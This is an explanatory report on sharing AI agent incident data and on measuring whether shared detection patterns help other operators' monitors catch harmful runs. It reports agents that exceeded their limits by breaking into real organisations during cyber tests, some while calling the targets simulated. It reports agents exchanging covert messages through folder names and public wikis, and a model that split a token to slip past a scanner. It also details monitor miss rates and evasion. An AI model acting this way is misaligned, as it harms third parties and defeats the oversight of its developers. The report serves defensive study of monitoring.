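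MITRE's AI Incident Sharing is open to many more organisations, since anyone can submit an incident. According to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024), those who submit one join a group that receives anonymised data on other incidents. Each record can cover the affected system and users, the attacker and how the incident was detected. MITRE's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) bases the format on STIX 2.1, an existing standard for describing cyber threats, which should make the format easier for security teams to adopt.

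The incident data is private, but MITRE also publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. Cunningham and Dotter report that the project's latest phase added more than 45 techniques and 20 case studies, with help from contributors including Microsoft, several banks and a hospital company. The project also produced its first rapid report on an emerging incident, and MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. Most channels can't offer as much, but these numbers only measure how much MITRE has published, not whether anyone detected an attack sooner.

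In the US, many industries have an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC), where members warn one another about attacks. Some of these centres already deal with AI, and the financial industry's centre worked with MITRE on the 2024 project. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a centre dedicated to AI, and Cybersecurity Dive names the Department of Homeland Security among the agencies responsible for it. In February 2026, a CISA official could not say when it would be finished and described an "ongoing policy dialogue", according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

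The technology industry's own centre had argued for the simpler solution of using existing centres in IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. This would probably suit most operators better, because a bank's agent faces many of the same attackers as the bank's other software. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* announced an organisation in October 2025 that could be confused with the government's planned centre, since it has the same name but is apparently unconnected. Companies that already work with CISA can use the voluntary process for AI-related cyber incidents in CISA's playbook (2025).

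The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor publish the incidents they collect. The database draws on news articles and reports from the public, while the monitor relies on news articles. Ezell and colleagues found that neither collects activity logs, system details or information about tools. They mention two crashes of the same self-driving vehicle, one after it braked unexpectedly and the other after it misread a stop sign. A broad classification could assign both crashes the same harm and technical cause, although an engineer would need to fix different things. Sidhu and colleagues add that the AI Incident Database hosts several classification systems, but that nobody has applied any of them to every entry. Both collections can alert an operator to a kind of problem it had not considered, but they would rarely provide enough detail to write a rule.

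The newest initiative is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. Signers commit to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", and the text describes rapid alerts as essential. It covers serious control incidents and warning signs of serious harm, so near misses could count. However, the passage on how this would work refers only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", and no shared alert system exists yet. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA has complained that the document is too weak.

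The list of signers has also varied. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) names nine states and nine companies, including Hugging Face. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) gives a Canadian list of six states, ten companies and four civil society groups. Amazon, Google and Meta are on neither list, so half of the Frontier Model Forum's members have signed.

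An operator with several versions of an incident could divide them among these channels:

| Channel | Forms it suits best | Who would receive them |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Test cases, redacted transcripts | Six large developers |
| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Structured records, redacted transcripts | Approved contributors |
| ATLAS | Patterns, narrative case studies | Anyone |
| Industry centres | Indicators, detection rules | Members in one industry |
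| AI Incident Database | Narrative reports | Anyone |

### Why companies hold back

The company that shares an incident bears most of the burden, while other companies get most of the benefit. MITRE gives access in exchange for submissions, which is a sensible answer to free-riding, but a company could get in by submitting a trivial report. This arrangement also does little for an operator such as the online shop, which may have no incident to submit but could still use a warning. The AI Incident Database ranks its contributors on a public leaderboard, which encourages people to submit more reports but not necessarily more detailed ones.

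Companies also worry about being sued over what they share. The US law on sharing cyber threat data gives them some protection, but only until 11 December 2026. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it to 2035. Even if extended, the law might not protect a company that described its own agent's misconduct, because an agent that breaks a rule without an attacker's help may not count as a cyber threat.

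The Frontier Model Forum has a related concern that companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report to the authorities. It recommends keeping information sharing separate from mandatory reporting. This is reasonable for an early sign of trouble, but a company that tells competitors about a serious incident should still have to report it to the authorities.

Competition law is a problem because rivals who meet to discuss safety could also discuss prices or release dates. The Forum limits this risk with its narrow categories and list of permitted uses. A US government council used to protect participating companies from competition and regulatory claims over what they discussed there. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* explains that the council's replacement lacks these protections.

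Anonymity helps companies that fear for their reputation, but it is weak in a small group. If one of six developers describes an incident involving an unusual product, the other five can probably guess whose it was. Pustozerova and colleagues point to European aviation, which has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. It removes identifying details and avoids punishing people for making a report, so a duty to report can coexist with protection for people who report. Aviation built these protections on a long tradition of investigating accidents, so AI companies may not immediately trust a similar promise.

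Customers may object to sharing even a redacted transcript, and their contracts may forbid it. An operator can then re-enact the incident with invented emails and files and share that transcript instead. The agent may behave differently the second time, so the operator should label the transcript as a reconstruction and note any steps the agent did not repeat.

The last difficulty is that some reports will be false. Attackers who know the reporting format can design an attack that leaves no trace in its fields, or attack a company in order to force it to disclose its secrets. Pustozerova and colleagues also warn that false reports can expose a competitor's data even if a database publishes only totals and averages. Suppose a database publishes the average loss for a type of incident once it has five reports. A competitor files four false ones, each claiming a loss of £10,000, and waits for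 the victim's report. If the published average is £48,000, the competitor can work out the victim's loss:

5 × £48,000 − 4 × £10,000 = £200,000

The database could prevent this version of the trick by checking who is reporting and counting organisations instead of reports. A false report from a genuine member is harder to detect, particularly if the member's own agent has falsified the log. A hash chain would not expose this, so the recipient should ask for evidence from a second source, such as the payment company or mail gateway. The recipient should also test any shared pattern on its own old logs before letting it block anything, because incorrect rules can spread through the same channels.

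## Testing whether shared incidents improve detection elsewhere

A pattern such as the one written from EchoLeak is worth sharing only if it helps other operators catch harmful runs that their monitors would otherwise miss. An operator can test this on a deployment that did not supply the incident. It collects runs that people have already labelled harmful or harmless and puts them through its monitor twice, with and without the shared pattern. It then compares the recall, which is the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags:

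gain = recall with the pattern − recall without it

The false-positive rate, the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags, has to be the same with and without the pattern, because any monitor catches more harmful runs if its operator lets it flag more runs. Suppose the test set has 100 harmful runs and 10,000 harmless ones. Without the pattern, the monitor flags 40 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1%. With the pattern, it flags 55 harmful runs and 250 harmless ones. The operator might have got much of that 15-percentage-point increase in detection by making the old monitor less strict. The operator should therefore make the new version stricter until it also flags only 100 harmless runs. If it then catches 46 harmful runs, the gain from the pattern is six percentage points.

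Even those six points could be due to chance. Suppose the new version caught eight runs that the old one missed, and missed two that the old one caught. If the pattern made no difference, either version would be equally likely to be the one that caught each of those ten runs, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 11% of the time. Most operators will never record 100 harmful runs, so a convincing test probably needs runs from several operators.

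The pattern's author should finish it before seeing the test runs, and those runs should not include the incident the pattern came from. Engineers should also put the same amount of work into both versions of the monitor. If they spend two weeks fitting the pattern to their system and no time improving the old monitor, the test will partly measure the effect of the extra work.

### Why a pattern may not carry over

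A detection pattern can fail when tools differ slightly, even inside one company. OpenAI's agents first left messages for one another as files on the package server. In July, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, the agents put their messages in folder names instead. A detection rule that checked file contents would have missed the July messages, although the agents were using the same server for the same purpose.

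Whether a detection rule works in another deployment also depends on what the agents there are allowed to do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for several developers, ran hacking tests in which the models were supposed to have no internet access, so any contact with a public website was a sign of trouble. In similar tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools (OpenAI, 2026). A rule that flagged any contact with a public website would have flagged ordinary work in AISI's tests.

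Models differ in what they do and how they explain it. In one incident Anthropic investigated, Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems while repeatedly writing that they were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website and attacked it anyway. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings simulated in its reasoning, but in 87% of its reasoning passages it treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. A monitor that looked for an agent calling the internet a simulation would have caught Mythos 5 but missed the early Opus 4.6, even though both were doing hacking exercises built by the same company.

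The task affects how much harmless activity looks harmful. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* points out that existing monitoring tools and most classifiers flag most of what a model legitimately does in a hacking test. The incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. An operator who wanted few false positives would have to make such a monitor flag so little that it might miss the incidents too.

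Reviewers can also undo a gain in detection by dismissing correct alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false positives, so some of those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If a pattern raises a monitor's recall from 40% to 60% but reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of the true alerts, the operator will act on only 45% of the harmful runs. A full test would therefore include the reviewers' decisions.

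### The searches that followed OpenAI's disclosure

The events of summer 2026 are the best-known example of one company's incident leading others to discover their own. OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cybersecurity tests for cases where Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason for the search.

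The search covered 141,006 runs. By the next day, Anthropic had identified three incidents, involving six runs (about one in 23,500), in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. All three incidents involved Irregular's test environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic could reach two of the three victims at first, and neither had noticed the break-in.

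Anthropic asked whether an agent had reached the internet when it shouldn't have, a question broad enough to cover incidents with different causes. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agent exploited a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, while Anthropic's incidents began with a configuration error. A search for OpenAI's exact exploit would have found none of Anthropic's cases.

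However, the AI agent that Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a batch of them. Staff found the batch in August while gathering records for METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. The model tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so. It then broke into another organisation's system and, as SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* recounts, stopped only when it used up its computing allowance.

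Anthropic missed this incident because it had never searched the transcripts that contained signs of it. Even with an excellent search pattern, an operator can miss an old incident if it doesn't know where all its logs are.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

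Finding four known incidents again is a useful check, but it does not measure recall. Anthropic already knew what those incidents looked like when it designed the search, and nobody knows how many others there were. The search either did not cover the runs with the visa applications described earlier or did not bring them to anyone's attention. Anthropic rates those applications as minor, and they don't contradict its conclusion.

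The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that few other companies could repeat the scan. To help a small operator, a shared pattern would have to work on a much smaller budget.

### How Meta, Google and Wikimedia found out

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular worked on the problem with a customer, evidently Anthropic, then reviewed its own logs and found that other developers' models had done the same thing. On 29 July, Irregular notified OpenAI of an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. OpenAI's disclosure eight days earlier had led, through Anthropic and Irregular, to the discovery of another OpenAI incident.

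*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann, 2026) reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta then confirmed the case on 5 August. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". Meta promised to publish a full account after its investigation.

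Google confirmed on 18 September that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to the Wall Street Journal report that Willison (2026) quotes, Gemini guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google said it had not thought the events worth disclosing because Gemini caused no harm and stopped each time it recognised a real company. Kerns (2026) reports that the events happened during a cybersecurity test and that Gemini apparently took no information.

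The table separates the discoveries from the public confirmations, which often had different causes.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| 23–24 July | Anthropic found three incidents | OpenAI's public disclosure |
| Late July | Irregular found related incidents at other developers | Its work with a customer, evidently Anthropic |
| 29 July | OpenAI learned of its incident in Irregular's tests | A notice from Irregular |
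| 5 August | Meta confirmed its incident | A press report |
| August | Anthropic found its January incident | Gathering transcripts for METR |
| 18 September | Google confirmed its incidents | Questions from The Wall Street Journal |
| By early October | Wikimedia found activity by OpenAI's agents on its sites | Reports that agents had used other websites |

It is less clear how Meta and Google first learned of their incidents. The Jerusalem Post reported that the Hugging Face attack prompted both companies to search their own records. But *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular, the company that ran the tests, says it told the relevant developers in late July. That notice is a simpler explanation, though the two accounts could both be true.

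Wikimedia's experience shows that a victim can benefit from other victims' reports. After researchers found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on public wikis, Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, investigated whether the agents had used its sites too. It found edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool, and hundreds of thousands of data queries. Willison dates the first edit to 12 May, so Wikimedia had apparently missed the activity for months.

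### What the searches can establish

There is good evidence that OpenAI's disclosure caused Anthropic's search. Anthropic gives it as the reason, and the search began two days after OpenAI's announcement. Transcripts from April had been available for about three months, but Anthropic didn't find the break-ins until that search.

The evidence that sharing improves detection in general is much weaker. There was no comparison group of similar developers that had not heard about the attack, so nobody knows how many incidents the developers that had heard about it would have found anyway. Anthropic might have found some of its incidents through a routine review. Companies that searched and found nothing may also not have reported it, which would make such searches look more productive than they are.

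The incidents at the four developers are not independent either. Irregular says the later public disclosures all refer to the same underlying issue its customer disclosed on 30 July. The fictional company in one exercise shared its name with a real website, and several developers' models attacked that site. Constantin rightly describes this as largely one problem at one supplier. An incident is easy to recognise at another company that used the same test with the same fault. In this case, telling Irregular's other customers to check their runs was probably better than giving them a pattern.

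Anthropic searched its old logs after learning that agents in a sealed test might reach the internet. It also did not transfer a pattern to a live monitor. Such a search is valuable, but it can succeed even if the same pattern would be useless live, because investigators can spend days checking thousands of doubtful cases, while a live monitor has to flag an action before the harm occurs.

AISI's tests offer a rare example of live detection in the same period. They began on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. On 28 July, security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and AISI contained the activity within about an hour, much faster than the developers' responses. But there is no sign that AISI based its monitoring rule on OpenAI's incident, and ordinary network monitoring may have been enough to detect the transfers.

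### Matching credentials on 20 July

The day before the disclosure, OpenAI and Hugging Face showed how useful indicators can be. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in someone else's account on an outside service. The responders asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own break-in. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account while investigating. OpenAI says these matches connected the two investigations.

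Very few attackers would have the same credentials, server address and storage account, so three exact matches made a coincidence very unlikely. A general pattern such as credential theft could not have done this, because many attackers steal credentials.

However, the comparison would not count towards the gain defined above, because both companies were looking at the same incident. Hugging Face's indicators helped OpenAI identify its own agents' past attack, not a new attack on someone else. The attack on Hugging Face had also ended a week earlier. Had the companies compared the server address on 17 July, they might have made the connection three days sooner, but still too late to prevent the break-in.

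### Replaying an incident through a new monitor

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly and OpenAI already used such monitors elsewhere.

But OpenAI had studied the incident closely before it made the calculation. The company says that it improved its reviews of old transcripts for this kind of behaviour "with the benefit of hindsight". If the live monitor drew on the same work, replaying the July attack is weaker evidence that the monitor would catch an attack OpenAI had not already studied. OpenAI gives no false-positive rate for the replay, so outsiders cannot tell how many harmless runs would have triggered the same alarm.

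An alarm would also have helped only if someone had acted on it, and staff had already let the evaluation continue after the 27 June alert. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for severe alerts may therefore matter as much as the new monitor. A fair test of the whole system would use a different incident and include the people who respond to alerts.

Anthropic published more detailed replays, which are more informative because some of the monitors had not been built for these incidents. It tested several on the three incidents from July:

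- Its cyber classifiers block users from carrying out attacks with Claude.
- Auto mode checks an agent's proposed actions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.
- An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards, mainly to look for catastrophic sabotage.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers: turns flagged | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
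| Auto mode: actions blocked | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor: actions flagged | About 1% | About 50% during the attack | Flagged only because the model wrote about the harm |

The cyber classifiers would not have distinguished these runs from harmless ones, although their results look best. They flagged the instructions within the first 7,000 tokens because the instructions described a hacking exercise. They also flagged many actions before the models had reached the internet. They would presumably have stopped most of Anthropic's legitimate hacking tests too, so a test needs a fixed false-positive rate.

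Auto mode's results varied by a factor of nine between incidents. Anthropic suspects that it did badly on the internal model's run because that run looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the monitor had instructions to allow. Results varied this much even though all three incidents came from the same developer and testing partner, so an operator shouldn't assume that a monitor's success on another company's incident will carry over to its own.

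Changing a monitor to catch one incident can make it miss another. The offline monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. But in the internal model's run, the monitor flagged only the reasoning, so removing the reasoning from every run would have made it miss that incident.

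Anthropic reports that the live monitors it built afterwards catch these behaviours reliably. Like OpenAI's claim, this result is based on known incidents, so it provides little evidence of how well the monitors would detect unfamiliar ones.

### Controlled studies of transfer

In controlled studies, researchers can test monitors on cases they held back. *Rapid Response* by Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) is an early and encouraging example about chatbot jailbreaks. They gave a defence one example of each jailbreaking strategy and had a language model write many similar ones. The best of their five methods trained a classifier on these to block suspicious requests.

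The defence cut the success rate of attacks like the examples by a factor of more than 240, and that of a separate set of less similar jailbreaks by a factor of more than 15. If 240 in 1,000 attacks succeeded before, about one in 1,000 of the similar attacks and 16 in 1,000 of the less similar ones would succeed afterwards. The defence transferred well, but it helped considerably less against the less similar attacks. All the attacks were requests to a chatbot, whereas an agent's harmful run may consist of hundreds of actions that each look ordinary.

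Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) came closer to the test defined above in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its text. The researchers trained probes on simple examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, then tested them on different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading. When set to flag 1% of ordinary chats, the probes caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

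These results show that a detector can learn something general from a narrow set of examples. But the researchers used the same model throughout, and ordinary chats are much easier to distinguish from deception than, say, legitimate negotiations are. Also, an operator that rents a model from a developer usually can't read the model's internal activity. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues consider the performance insufficient for a robust defence.

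Agent monitors have had more mixed results. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions of harmful behaviour and used them to generate two sets of 1,000 artificial agent transcripts. They used these transcripts to adjust the monitors' instructions, then tested the monitors on 7,500 transcripts from more realistic environments that they had not used for the adjustment. The monitors picked up a meaningful signal in the new environments, which supports the idea of sharing written descriptions of behaviour.

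However, tuning the monitors on the artificial examples soon stopped helping. Trying a range of simple instructions worked as well as more elaborate methods, and further tuning made the monitors overfit the artificial examples. An operator that receives a pattern should therefore be wary of repeatedly refining it on the sender's incident.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested classifiers that detect attacks, using 18 collections of prompts that covered jailbreaks, harmful requests and hidden instructions. Researchers usually mix the collections and set some prompts aside for testing. Fomin instead held back one whole collection at a time, much as one would hold back a whole deployment. The usual method overstated the classifiers' ability to rank attacks above harmless prompts by 8.4 percentage points. For individual collections, the difference in accuracy ranged from 1 to 25 percentage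 points.

This was partly because the classifiers had learned features that identified the collection rather than the attack. A classifier trained on one company's incidents could similarly learn to recognise that company's log format. Fomin also tested whether two widely used safety classifiers and a language model acting as a judge could detect hidden instructions aimed at agents. They detected only 7% to 37% of the instructions.

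Some guardrails are designed to learn as they work. *AGrail*, by Luo, Dai and colleagues (2025), keeps a memory of the safety checks it has generated for earlier actions, and reuses and revises them for new ones. Luo and colleagues report that it transfers across different agents' tasks. This is promising for an operator with several kinds of agent, but the study tested only whether one system can reuse its own experience. Another operator would have to trust the imported memory and adapt it to its own tools and permissions.

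Federated learning lets participants train a classifier together without sharing the incidents themselves. Each participant trains a copy on its own data and sends only the changes to a central server, which combines them. Jayathilaka (2025) applied this method to prompts containing malicious instructions and found that the combined classifier performed about as well as one trained on all the data in one place.

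That comparison measures how much performance is lost by keeping data private. An operator deciding whether to join also needs to know how well a classifier trained only on its own data would do. *Cerberus* (Naseri, Han and colleagues, 2022) set out all three options for predicting attacks on companies' networks: training alone, federated training and pooling the data. It also examined how much each participant contributed and gained, because an average improvement can hide participants that would have done better alone. A federated study of agent incidents would need the same design.

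### What threat feeds have achieved

Computer security companies have shared indicators for decades, mainly through threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of items such as the internet addresses of known attackers. Researchers have measured some of the results of this sharing.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and eight of malicious files. Most addresses appeared in only one feed. The researchers also checked feeds against independent records of computers scanning the internet for weaknesses. Most feeds listed fewer than 2% of these computers, and coverage was only about 10% for the largest and most active ones. Larger feeds were not necessarily better.

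*A Different Cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading paid threat intelligence providers and found almost no overlap between their indicators. Even for 22 groups of attackers that both providers claimed to follow, the average overlap was 2.5% to 4.0%. When an indicator did appear in both feeds, one provider listed it about a month after the other on average.

Low overlap may mean that each feed contributes something the others lack, which is a reason to combine them. It may also mean that each feed covers so few attacks that even the combined feeds would miss most of them. The coverage figures from Li and colleagues make the second explanation hard to dismiss. AI incident sharing could have the same problem, because companies can share only what they notice, and many of the 2026 incidents went unnoticed for months.

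Bouwman and colleagues also interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid feeds. Poor coverage bothered them less than one might expect. They cared more about saving their analysts' time, and they judged the feeds mostly by informal impressions. Customer satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a feed helps detect more attacks. The improvements that the Frontier Model Forum reports from sharing among its members are also weak evidence of better detection.

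These studies measured the contents of the feeds but not their effects on the companies that used them. In *Controlled Data Sharing for Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*, Freudiger, De Cristofaro and Brito (2015) came closer to measuring a benefit. They used two months of data from DShield, which collects firewall logs from many organisations. The data contained about two billion suspicious addresses. They predicted which addresses would attack each organisation next, using its own logs with or without data from selected partners. Sharing improved accuracy by up to 105% on average, which would raise 20 correct predictions to 41. They also reported fewer false positives.

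Three years later, Melis, Pyrgelis and De Cristofaro (2018) reached a less favourable conclusion in *On Collaborative Predictive Blacklisting*. They rebuilt this system and an older one and examined the errors more closely. Sharing helped the systems predict more attacks, but it also produced so many false positives that overall accuracy was poor. A combined design gave a better balance. Their results are a good reason to distrust any claim about sharing that reports only the additional attacks caught.

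Agent incidents may transfer better than internet addresses in one respect, because different developers' agents may misbehave similarly if they were trained similarly. But an internet address means the same thing in every company's log, while the meaning of "the agent exceeded its permissions" depends on what each company allows.

### A trial that developers could run now

The developers involved in the 2026 incidents already have much of what a proper trial requires. For example, OpenAI could write a detection pattern from the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic could run it on its own transcripts. Anthropic would need to report only how many harmful runs it caught and how many harmless runs it flagged, with and without the pattern. Neither company would have to share transcripts. The developers should count all of Irregular's tests as one deployment, because incidents with the same faulty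 setup would make patterns seem to transfer between deployments more easily than they do.

The shortage of harmful runs would be the main difficulty, but developers can produce more in simulations. Anthropic has already built a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack as a test for its own models. None of its eight production models attacked the simulated site. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. At that rate, about 263 runs would provide 100 harmful examples:

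100 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 263

The true rate could be from about 26% to 52%, so Anthropic might need between 190 and 385 runs. Runs in which the same model behaved well would be useful as harmless examples, because they would involve the same task and tools.

Simulated runs may be easier to detect than real ones. Anthropic's exploits were deliberately simple, and a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently or explain itself more openly. The companies should also test the pattern on any real incidents they have, even if there are only a few. A monitor that detects 90 of 100 simulated attacks but misses the January break-in would need more work before anyone shared it.

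## Controlling false positives from shared patterns

A pattern can pass such a trial and still be unusable because it produces more alarms than the recipient has time to read. Precision, the share of flagged runs that are harmful, is the figure that matters most to the people reading the alarms. An operator can calculate it from the base rate b (the share of all runs that are harmful), the recall r and the false-positive rate f.

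Take N runs. Of these, bN are harmful, and the monitor flags rbN of them. The other (1 − b)N are harmless, and the monitor flags f(1 − b)N of those. Dividing the harmful flagged runs by all the flagged runs gives:

precision = r × b ÷ (r × b + f × (1 − b))

*The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins to computer systems. Axelsson gave the example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because there are so many healthy people that the few who wrongly test positive still far outnumber the sick. Break-ins are also rare, so Axelsson concluded that the false-positive rate is the limiting factor in the performance of such software.

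### Six harmful runs in 141,006

After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found six affected ones, which gives a realistic base rate of about 0.004%. A monitor with 95% recall would have caught 5.7 of those six on average. The table shows how many harmless runs it would also have flagged. The last column is based on half an hour per alarm, close to the 27 minutes that experts needed per failure in the Who&When study.

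| False-positive rate | False alarms | Precision | Time to review every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% | 708 hours |
| 0.1% | 141 | 3.9% | 73 hours |
| 0.01% | 14 | 29% | 10 hours |
| 0.001% | 1 | 80% | 4 hours |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, a reviewer would read about 250 harmless runs for every harmful one, and one person would need 18 weeks to review all the flagged runs. Perfect recall would hardly help, since precision would still be about 0.4%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would reduce the work to little more than a day.

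Half an hour may also be too little to review runs like these. According to Anthropic, each run in the incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work. A reviewer who read only the part around the flagged action might miss the instruction that explained it.

Anthropic found six harmful runs but may have missed others, so the true base rate may be higher. If there were 12, precision at a false-positive rate of 0.01% would rise from 29% to 45%. At a rate of 1%, precision would be only 4% even with 60 harmful runs, so most of an operator's alarms would still be false even if many incidents had gone undiscovered.

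The base rate in ordinary work may differ from the rate in hacking tests that were accidentally connected to the internet. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of one of Anthropic's model reports, gives some idea of the rate in ordinary work. It reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its replies, and clearly dishonest behaviour in fewer than 0.0002%. These are shares of single replies, so they cannot be used directly in a calculation about whole runs.

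### What developers have published about their alarms

Few developers publish enough data to calculate their monitors' precision. Anthropic has published the most, and its figures show that precision depends heavily on having software screen the alarms first.

The first scan in Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts to find four incidents, which Anthropic now counts as seven runs. That is more than a million flags for each harmful run. At half an hour per transcript, people would have needed 4.6 million hours to read everything flagged. Such a scan is still useful as a filter if a model reads the flagged transcripts and someone checks how often the model is wrong.

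Anthropic's routine monitoring of its own staff's agents leaves much less for people to review. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that a second filter removes false positives and passes about 50 transcripts a week to researchers. At half an hour each, reviewing them takes 25 hours. The number is low partly because Anthropic does not check everything. It sends every reply from some common agent scaffolds to one of its monitors, but samples only 0.2% of certain other traffic that uses tools. According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all occurred in this thinly sampled traffic, where a shared pattern would miss any run that was not sampled.

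Alarms can be wrong even when they are very rare. For nearly a year, a faulty setting left Anthropic's data-labelling contractors without the classifiers that block dangerous biological requests, across about 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had. Apart from deliberate tests, the search flagged 62, and none showed concerning misuse.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the clearest error rates. In auto mode, a fast classifier checks an agent's proposed action, and a slower one reconsiders anything the fast one flags. The results cover 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

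| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real unwanted actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both classifiers | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If one action in 1,000 were harmful, the fast classifier's precision would be about 1%, and the pair's would be about 17%. But the pair misses more than twice as many unwanted actions as the fast classifier. Its 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

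Even 0.4% adds up over a long run. If an agent takes 200 actions that the classifiers check, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful block is:

1 − 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 55%

An operator comparing monitors should therefore ask whether a false-positive rate refers to actions or runs. Anthropic limits the disruption from false alarms by letting a blocked agent continue. The agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that auto mode did at least as well as manual approval on every measure, including in a study with 1,053 paid testers. Manual approval is a weak baseline, though, since users accept 93% of the requests they see.

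OpenAI has published more detail about how it monitors its own agents than about how often the monitors are wrong. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. In one task, a scanner detected an authentication token and blocked the model. The model then split the token in two and rejoined the pieces later, so that the whole token never passed through the scanner. OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that evaluates the whole run, because each step can look acceptable by itself.

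This monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false. OpenAI deliberately made the first version cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less. It gives no figures for interruptions or false alarms, so an outsider cannot calculate the monitor's precision or tell how many more incidents it misses because of the adjustments. Asking the user is quick and easy, because the user knows what the agent was supposed to do. But the user also wants the work finished, which is a reason to have someone else review the most serious alarms.

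### A precise rule in the wrong place

The formula also shows why the same pattern can have different precision in different deployments. The base rate and the false-positive rate both depend on what agents normally do in each one.

Suppose a developer writes a pattern for a sealed test environment. The pattern flags any run in which an agent scans a network, tries a password it has found and then connects to an outside machine. Of 10,000 runs, 10 are harmful. The pattern flags nine of these and two harmless runs, so its precision is 82%.

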